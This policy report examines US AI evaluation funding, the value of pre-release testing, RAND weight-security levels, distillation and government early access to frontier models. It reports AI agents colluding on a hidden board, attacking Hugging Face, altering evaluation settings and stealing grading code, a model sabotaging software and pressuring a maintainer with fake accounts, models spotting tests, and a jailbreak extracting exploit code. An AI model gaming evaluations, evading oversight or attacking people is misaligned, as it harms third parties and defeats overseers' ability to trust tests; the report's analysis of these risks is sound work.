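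For fiscal year 2026, Congress again allowed CAISI "up to" $10 million, as Federal Budget IQ reported. That money was part of the "no less than" $55 million that the same agreement gave to AI work at CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the administration asks to add $16 million and 34 new positions to a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. In June, Gates and Szakal (2026) put the total at $28 million in *NIST Budget Update*, and the House and Senate had not yet agreed on a budget.

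| Source of the figure | Money per year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, fiscal year 2026 | Up to $10 million | Slightly more than 20 in late 2025 |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $27 million | 34 more |
| CNAS | $59.2 million | 100 |
| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million | Not specified |
| IFP | At least $84 million | 184 |

IFP considers both its own figure and the America First Policy Institute's to be minimums, because managing a response to automated AI research would probably take far more. CNAS's 100 people would include ten specialists each for hacking, biology and Chinese Communist Party influence on models, five for other foreign threats, and 20 general evaluators and AI scientists. CNAS assumes salaries of $190,000, but NIST budgets about $144,000 or $169,000 for each new scientist, so it might struggle to fill the posts even if Congress pays for them.

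With the requested increase, NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029. Without it, NIST expects to publish four, rising to five. Eight reports would not cover every important release, though some of the money would go to rapid tests that may never become public. Since the request, the centre has stopped publishing its research, so Congress may struggle to check what it is paying for.

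Outside help can let the centre do more on a small budget. In October the data company Scale released DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Congress could also make the centre harder to close by establishing it in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill in June to do this and authorise the centre's funding, though an authorisation doesn't itself provide money.

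### Why testing is getting harder

Testers need tasks that the best models sometimes fail, and they are running out. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reported that public models could complete half of a set of tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). The length of tasks that models could complete at that rate was doubling about every 3.6 months.

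Suppose an agency wanted 100 tasks of that length and paid three people to attempt each one. The attempts would take 8,100 hours, or about four and a half years of full-time work for one person. If the trend continued for another year, models would be completing tasks ten times as long, and the same comparison would take 45 years. The agency could use fewer people or estimate the times, but then it would know less about what the scores mean. It could also test a model's skills separately, but a model that does well on each part of a job may still fail at the whole job.

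Scores can also be too low. CAISI capped how much text a model could process on most tasks and how many messages it could send on ExploitBench. An attacker with more money could let the model run for longer. A cautious tester should therefore report results as the minimum a model can do, without claiming that it can't do more.

More staff and computing power would reduce these problems, but would help less with models that recognise tests, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test can get a perfect score. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but doing so creates other dangers.

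### Tests that caused harm

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 began in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration…*. About 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR thought the agents' main motive was to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

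According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. An evaluator who missed this would have had a security breach and an unreliable score.

The same month, the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The Institute said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic noted in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off.

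Testers have good reasons to remove a model's safeguards and give it internet access. Safeguards hide what the model can do, and without internet access it may not show how it would behave online. But both choices make an escape more likely to hurt someone. A better compromise would be to test the model on an imitation internet inside a sealed network, monitored by people who can stop the test, although the OpenAI agents were also supposed to be isolated.

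The Institute then replayed its scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked no less often, although in separate conversations it often said that such an attack would be harmful. So asking a model about its behaviour is a poor substitute for watching it. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test. Their behaviour may have improved, or they may have become better at spotting tests, and the Institute can't determine which from the attack rate alone.

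### What a test is worth

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it improves a choice:

value of a test = expected cost of the best choice without the test − expected cost when choosing after seeing the result

The information from a test never has negative value for someone who interprets the result correctly, if the test is free and harmless. It has no value if every possible result leads to the same choice.

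Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials think a new model has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster if released. The disaster would do 100 units of harm, and holding the model back would lose 10 units of benefits whether or not the model is dangerous. Without a test, release would do 5 units of harm on average, so the officials allow it. They would hold the model back only if they thought the chance of disaster was above 10 percent.

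Suppose a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe, so the test fails 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones. A model that fails therefore has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, and the officials hold it back.

Holding back 135 models costs 1,350 units, and the ten dangerous models that pass cost 1,000. The average is 2.35 units per model, so the test is worth 2.65. Changing the assumptions changes this a lot:

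| Situation | Average cost | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 5.00 | – |
| Perfect test | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| Test catches 80% of dangerous models | 2.35 | 2.65 |
| Test catches 20%, because models recognise it | 5.00 | 0 |
| Test catches 80%, but nobody can hold a model back | 5.00 | 0 |
| Test catches 80%, but people become careless after a pass | 5.35 | −0.35 |

In the fourth row, a model that fails the test has only a 9.5 percent chance of being dangerous, so the officials would release it anyway. So a test can become worthless even though it still detects some dangerous models.

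The last row shows the effect of false assurance. Suppose hospitals and power companies treat a pass as proof of safety and drop other precautions, so that a disaster would now do 400 units of damage. The ten dangerous models that pass then do so much damage that everyone would have been better off without the test. A model that passes still has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, which people can easily forget if they are told only that the government has tested it.

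### Who can act on a bad result?

CAISI can't block a release, so another part of the government would have to find a legal power that fits the case, which could take longer than the test. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Without the text, outsiders can't tell what a developer must do after failing a test or what passing one is supposed to mean.

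IFP thinks CAISI's autonomy matters more than its size. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and to place staff inside AI companies. It also suggests that CAISI pay for priority safety work there, for instance by subsidising computing power for alignment teams. These arrangements could lead to action on a bad test result without a formal ban, as long as the official is willing to listen and the company cooperates. It would be harder to act if the company refused, so CNAS's plan for compulsory testing would need to cover both the test and what happens after a failure.

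The government also needs to hear about problems that companies find in their own tests. According to IFP, neither of the main state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident. The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally.

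### Does testing help in every future?

The value of a test also varies greatly between futures. In a race with China, holding a model back might mean a loss of 30 units instead of 10. A failed test would still mean about a 30 percent chance of disaster, but the expected damage would be slightly less than 30 units, so the officials would release the model anyway. If progress stalled and only 1 percent of models were dangerous, a model that failed would have about a 7 percent chance of being dangerous, and they would still release it. If they thought half of all new models were dangerous, they would hold a model back even if it passed.

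So this test helps most when officials are undecided. Testing capacity is still useful in other cases, because a better test could change the decision in any of these futures, and an existing team can build one sooner. It would also help if officials had options less drastic than stopping a release, such as limiting it to vetted customers or requiring one more safeguard, because they would be willing to take those steps on weaker evidence.

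For testing to be better than nothing however AI develops, the tests must be secure and people must not read too much into a pass. It is already clear who can act on the results when the government buys models, because an agency can refuse to buy one that tests badly. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support the evaluation of models for USAi, the government's shared AI platform, before agencies buy them. Those tests would be worth running even if AI progress stalled.

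## Does protecting model weights help whatever the future holds?

Anyone who steals a frontier model's weights can use the model without its developer's safeguards. Basic protection against theft would be worth having even if AI progress stalled. Protection against the world's best intelligence agencies costs far more, and its value depends mostly on how much more capable the model is than anything the thief could get another way.

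### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why weights are worth stealing. They combine the results of everything that went into training, including the data, the engineers' improvements and the compute. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while RAND put the cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $7 for a million words. A thief would need chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (its structure before training), but might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

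A developer can't take back a stolen copy of its model's weights. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked. RAND's examples of leaked models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

But someone who steals the weights doesn't get the training data or the skill to build the next model, and the stolen copy goes out of date as the developer improves its own version. Running many copies also takes many chips. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China, so a Chinese company probably couldn't use a stolen model on the same scale as its American owner.

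These limits would matter less if the stolen model could do AI research. IFP expects foreign governments to prioritize stealing such a model, because they could use it to automate training their own models.

The know-how for improving AI systems is harder to guard than model weights. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), some techniques can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Weights fill terabytes, so a company has a better chance of noticing or slowing their theft.

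### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 research team interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government information-security specialists. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each class. A system at a given level should usually stop the matching class of attacker and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of protection |
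|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login and regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights on guarded servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of security |
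| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Storage on a completely isolated network; protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence; eight layers |

The team also listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories:

- running malicious code;
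- using stolen logins;
- breaking the system that controls access;
- going around the main defences;
- exploiting weaknesses particular to AI;
- eavesdropping or reaching isolated networks;
- getting physical access;
- tampering with suppliers' products;
- recruiting or pressuring staff.

A strong defence in one category doesn't make up for a weak one in another. A company with excellent encryption could still have its weights stolen if somebody left a less secure copy on another server.

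The hardware limits at SL4 rely on the weights being large. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets out only one megabyte per second, that is enough for more than 150,000 words of text each second, but copying the whole model would take 23 days. At 100 kilobytes per second, copying it would take over seven months, giving the company much longer to notice the theft. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive.

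The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Whether a company has reached SL4 is therefore partly a matter of opinion.

Attackers also improve, so a company that changed nothing could drop a level if AI gave criminals abilities that only state hackers had before. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes a break-in where people in a bug-hunting programme used one company's AI model against another company's product.

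### Why the highest level needs government help

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. A company can buy encryption and hire guards, but it has no intelligence service to detect foreign spies among its staff. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only government has the necessary powers and capabilities, including counterintelligence and isolated facilities at secure locations.

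Vetting staff is particularly difficult. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose a private version of government security clearances, with interviews, close monitoring and restrictions on people who leave, but they are not sure this would be enough. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, also wants the National Security Agency (NSA), US Cyber Command and the CIA to stage practice attacks on important AI systems every quarter, using techniques that commercial testers can't replicate.

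Companies also have too little reason to pay for this level of security themselves. Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report, gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden backdoor for use in wartime. The backdoor wouldn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company would gain little by looking for it. A company that spent heavily on security might also fall behind competitors that didn't. This is a good argument for subsidies or common rules, but it doesn't show that the government should hold the weights.

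A government vault for model weights could concentrate power in the same way as a government computing cluster. RAND's security levels are of little use for assessing this danger, because its analysis mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state acting in secret.

### Where the companies stood in late 2026

In 2025 Nevo found that the companies' public commitments fell well short of SL5. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

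On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who put both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

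The exact level is therefore uncertain, but according to Faisal, Anthropic had already conceded in its August risk report that sophisticated insiders, and state hackers using previously unknown software flaws, were "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The report added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* had described a similar finding about AI companies and data centres in 2025.

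Official guidance is at an early stage. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported guidelines for protecting weights. NIST has since drafted a security guideline that sets out a standard design for AI data centres. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the guideline also analyses how these centres' risks differ from those of older supercomputers. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data center security standards for AI* found that existing standards don't adequately protect checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training so they can restart after a failure. A thief could take a checkpoint instead of the finished model.

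IFP wants the Pentagon, intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centres to agree on guidelines for SL4 and SL5 security, and to build a prototype in a government facility. Companies could move a model there if it proved unusually dangerous. The facility could also hold models during testing, which would make an escape like the one at OpenAI in July less likely.

### What SL5 would cost, and how long it would take

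Thiergart and Tzfati's standard is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical work involves about 100 people from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Its members plan for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

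In their design, the developer's network has no connection to the internet. The weights stay in "enclaves" inside that network, each in a single building, and physical limits prevent large amounts of data from leaving. To move larger amounts between sites, staff would have to carry the data on encrypted drives. Companies that train one model across several distant data centres might have to stop, or find a very different way to do it.

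The chips are another obstacle. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on a separate processor for security, and that commercial designs don't defend against physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so companies need to request them from chipmakers long in advance.

A centre that only runs finished models would be much easier to build. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that such centres could reach SL5 with existing technology. They would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

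IFP cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for an enterprise-scale centre. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions. The proof of concept would cost less than the $84 million a year IFP wants for CAISI, but the full-scale facilities would be among the government's largest technology projects.

The Task Force's schedule may also be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues see the main user of SL5 as a company close to fully automating AI research, and OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the default path, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI research is automated.

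### Learning from a model without stealing it

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which involves sending the model a very large number of questions, recording the answers and training another model to produce similar ones. The copy is inexact, and a small model gains less from a large one than another large model would. But the rival needs only ordinary access to the service, and it avoids much of the compute that the original developer used for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

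In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract capabilities from American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that six companies were involved and listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets.

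Better security for the weights would not have prevented any of this. Developers can't keep a model's answers secret from the customers who buy them, but they can limit how many questions each customer asks and look for suspicious patterns. RAND's SL3 includes a limit of this kind. IFP suggests that companies share information about distillation attempts, with legal protection from antitrust claims, and that CAISI help them agree on minimum safeguards.

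Weight security is most useful for models that a company keeps to itself, because outsiders can't query those models and so can't distil them. Isolating the network also loses the company less business if the model has no customers.

### How much of a lead does security protect?

Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) say China's wide use of open-weight models is narrowing the gap with the United States. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's estimate for hacking ability in October was six to seven months. IFP used historical trends to put the general gap at about eight months.

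A thief who can download a similar model in three months gains about three months by stealing one. Suppose that a theft would wipe out the leader's whole advantage, and that strong security would cut the chance of theft from 60 percent to 10 percent. Those percentages are invented. If g is the gap in months, p the chance of theft and d the delay that security causes to the leader's own work, then

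expected lead = (1 − p) × (g − d)

The last column below gives the delay at which strong security would protect no more of the lead than weak security does.

| Estimate of the gap | Months | Expected lead, weak security | Expected lead, strong security, no delay | Delay that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general benchmarks | 3 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, hacking | 6.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
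| IFP, historical trend | 8 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| IFP, if companies also prevented distillation | 15 | 6.0 | 13.5 | 8.3 |
| IFP, best case with tighter chip controls | 24 | 9.6 | 21.6 | 13.3 |

A leader that is two years ahead could accept security that delayed it by over a year, but if it were only three months ahead, a two-month delay would do its lead more harm than good. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how much the strictest measures would reduce productivity, so it is hard to know whether those measures would help or hurt a real company's lead.

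Preventing distillation and preventing theft also make each other more valuable. The 15-month figure is the sum of IFP's eight months and an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would extend the lead by about seven months. By that estimate, stopping distillation would nearly double the lead that strong weight security protects, but a single successful theft could erase all of it.

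Raschka's three-month estimate probably understates the gap for the models most worth stealing. It covers only released models, and companies have more capable unreleased ones. Standard benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability, as CAISI found when GLM-5.2 did much worse on private questions.

The value of a lead also depends on the pace of research, as well as the lead's length. If AI systems were speeding up research tenfold, three months could contain two and a half years of progress at the earlier rate, which would make the same short lead far more valuable to a thief.

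### Does secrecy hide too much?

Marsh worries that very secure data centres would make it easier for a company to speed up its AI research in secret, because no leaks would alert outsiders. Marsh also suspects that good security would encourage racing, because a company that expects its models to be stolen has less reason to push ahead. The usual reply to the secrecy worry is that a company can lock up the weights and still disclose what the model can do, how much research it is automating and what has gone wrong, either to the public or to officials who test the model before release. IFP takes this approach, asking Congress for laws on incident reporting and whistleblower protection alongside its proposals on weight security. This is a good reply if someone can check what the company discloses. An SL5 site would let fewer people near the model and restrict what they could do after leaving,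 so fewer witnesses could contradict a false report. Disclosure also does little to address Marsh's concern about racing.

### Which level is worth having in which future?

SL3 comes closest to helping in every future. If progress stalled, competitors would catch up and the weights would lose most of their value, but many SL3 measures would still protect customers' data, source code and ordinary trade secrets. A full-scale SL5 facility would be mostly wasted in that case. Neither level would help if a developer had already published the model's weights.

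If progress is steady, stronger security mainly gives defenders more time. IFP estimated in August that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. That left defenders about four months to fix the software flaws such a model could find, and the extra time is useful only if they fix them.

A race would make SL4 and SL5 security far more valuable, especially if the United States wanted to use a long lead for safety research, as in Marsh's Plan B. A theft could erase that lead overnight, but security would not stop a rival from catching up through its own research.

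If people started to lose control of a model, limits on data leaving the building could stop it from copying itself elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, although their first draft includes no measures specifically for that threat. The comparison seems fair, since OpenAI's agents retrieved private grading code from the company's own computers in July. But the secure site could also delay outside help if the company hid the problem.

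Governments don't have to choose immediately between SL3 and a project costing tens of billions. Nevo proposes developing the tools for SL5 now without requiring companies to use them. But some decisions can't wait, because companies are building data centres very quickly. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that building in security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes necessary. A government that waited until a model clearly needed SL5 would probably be years too late to train it securely. A small pilot centre could run that model safely in the meantime, provided nobody had already stolen it.

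## What has early state access to frontier models meant in practice?

Early state access can mean three things, and a government can have any of them without the others. Government testers can examine a model before its release. Defenders, such as banks and power companies, can use it to fix their software before attackers get a similar model. Military and intelligence staff can run it on classified networks.

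| Kind of access | Who gets what | When | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | CAISI, the NSA and other agencies can probe the model and its safeguards | Before release; under the 2026 order, up to 30 days before the first outside partners | Voluntary agreements |
| Early use for defence | Selected organisations use the model to find and fix software flaws | Before the public | The developer's choice until mid-2026, now shared with the government |
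| Classified networks | Defence and intelligence staff use the model for their own work | Before or after public release | Contracts |

CNAS mainly wanted testing, whereas Mitre's advice to senators about computing for defence staff concerned classified networks.

### Voluntary testing agreements

In August 2024 CAISI, then under its old name, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its staff could test major new models before and after release but could not stop a release. In May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026). The post describes a practical checkpoint that has no legal force but is increasingly hard for serious developers to ignore.

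These agreements come closest to what most of the reports recommended. They cost little and left the decision with the company. Because they relied on goodwill, they offered no protection if a company stopped cooperating.

### Models on classified networks

Classified use developed separately, through government purchasing. Los Alamos has run OpenAI's models on a classified machine since 2025. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. These models refuse less often when given classified material.

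A developer can limit what customers do with a model by training it to refuse, by watching for misuse, or by writing limits into the contract. On a classified network the developer can see very little, so the contract matters more. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over their contract. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose.

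The administration responded by trying to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the two sides were still in court in August. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration.

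One can reasonably argue that elected officials, not a company, should decide which lawful military uses to allow. But the Pentagon could have acted on that view by buying from someone else. By also threatening the company's other business, it gave every later supplier a reason to accept whatever terms the government offers.

### The executive order of June 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April made officials want earlier warning of models that are good at hacking. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had called the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and slow American companies down. Trump said he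 didn't want to get in the way of the country's lead over China.

Twelve days later he signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The main change was a cut in the government's access period from 90 days to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The order works like this:

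1. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

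The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order does not limit how long the partner stage can last. The arrangement is voluntary, and under section 3(c) nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

The order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Separately, it directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence, including covered models where appropriate.

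A critic quoted in the forum post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* asked what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. The agencies probably couldn't make the model much safer in that time, but they could start fixing the software it might attack. Most of that work falls to the companies that maintain the software, so the partner stage may help defenders more than the government's own 30 days.

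### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of cyber defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards.

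Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

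The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day, with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

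Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the flaw look minor. The government has not published its letter. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that NSA reviewers as well as Amazon executives had raised concerns, so officials may have known something that Anthropic did not.

Weeks of testing before release did not prevent the model's sudden withdrawal. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls, so if Anthropic's account is correct, the department withdrew a model whose safeguards its own specialists rated highly.

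In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, but it thought the directive met none of those conditions.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

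OpenAI agreed to the request but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. On 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, the administration approved a broad one.

CNBC reported in July, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the government had taken over deciding which defenders get Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable models first. The companies had previously decided this themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. But a company waiting to launch may see little difference between needing approval and getting a request it dare not refuse.

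Both episodes happened before the voluntary framework existed. The order gave agencies 60 days to design it, and the final text is dated 31 July.

### Is it licensing?

Outsiders know little about the framework. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, cites people familiar with a meeting about it between officials and AI executives. By their account, the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, so in practice it mainly affects OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part.

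Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against concentrated executive power, sued for the text in September. As Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, it also asked which companies take part and what legal authority the framework rests on. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of them:

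- the framework itself, which is seven pages long;
- a draft executive order from May, which the government cited as its record on legal authority;
- 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which partners could have early access.

The government said it kept the partners secret because their names came from companies' confidential customer lists. This suggests that companies propose partners and officials clear them.

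In the Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner calls the result de facto licensing, because companies need permission in practice although no law requires it. His argument combines three points: the administration sets the standard, influences who gets early access, and has shown that it can remove a product from the market. In *The Many Open Questions*, written for Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose testers had worked on Fable before its launch.

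The legal position complicates both sides of this argument. Soon after the order, the legal website Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully impose mandatory licensing without statutory authority. The Commerce Department then used export controls instead, against only one company. Executives at other companies still told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards.

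The evidence supports Conner's description for the three companies at the frontier, but not for the whole industry. The exemption for open-weight models is a large gap, and an odd one from a safety point of view, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. Defenders of the exemption usually argue that open models lag behind, which makes the gap less dangerous today than it would be if they caught up.

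*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, takes a more favourable view of the order, arguing that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous ability. This is probably right, though a benchmark that stays classified does less to help developers plan or outsiders check the results.

### What the reports asked for and what was built

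CNAS and Rosen and Covino, whose reports made early access central, asked for something rather different:

| What the reports wanted | What existed by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| CNAS: CAISI as the lead agency for evaluation | The NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the order does not mention CAISI |
| CNAS: tests for help with biological and nuclear weapons | A threshold based on hacking ability alone |
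| CNAS: a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary arrangements fail | Voluntary testing, plus one improvised use of export controls |
| CNAS: regular reports to Congress | A secret framework, which several senators have written to ask about |
| Rosen and Covino: access to models that companies use internally | Access before a planned release |

Some of the differences have good explanations. The concern with Mythos was hacking, which the NSA knows more about than a civilian standards office does. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so early access to a model that finds software flaws could help it attack as well as defend. The order calls for "appropriate" limits on how agencies use the models they receive but doesn't specify them.

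The lack of access to internal models is more serious. The 30-day period depends on a planned release, so it would never begin if a company kept its best model to itself. IFP worries most that a company could use such a model to automate its own research. Anthropic has promised the government more than the order requires, including early access to its safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers and computing power for their research. But it also tied the early access to broad release. After the July incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI called for "greater visibility into internal deployments", according to the institute.

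### Does access help in every future?

Testing before release looks close to a no-regret measure if it only informs officials, but not if they can also hold a model back for reasons nobody else can check. Testing alone gives them warning with little downside, and they can ignore what they learn.

The invented example used earlier for the value of a test shows how much. There, a test that caught 80 percent of dangerous models was worth 2.65 units per model. Out of every 1,000 models, 855 were safe and passed, and holding one back cost 10 units. If officials also hold back a share q of those 855 for reasons unrelated to danger, then

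value of access = 2.65 − (855 × 10 × q) / 1,000 = 2.65 − 8.55q

The value reaches zero when q is about 0.31, which means officials block nearly a third of the safe models that pass. Above that rate, everyone would be better off without the test. The holds in June and July lasted only weeks, so they caused much smaller direct losses than the example assumes.

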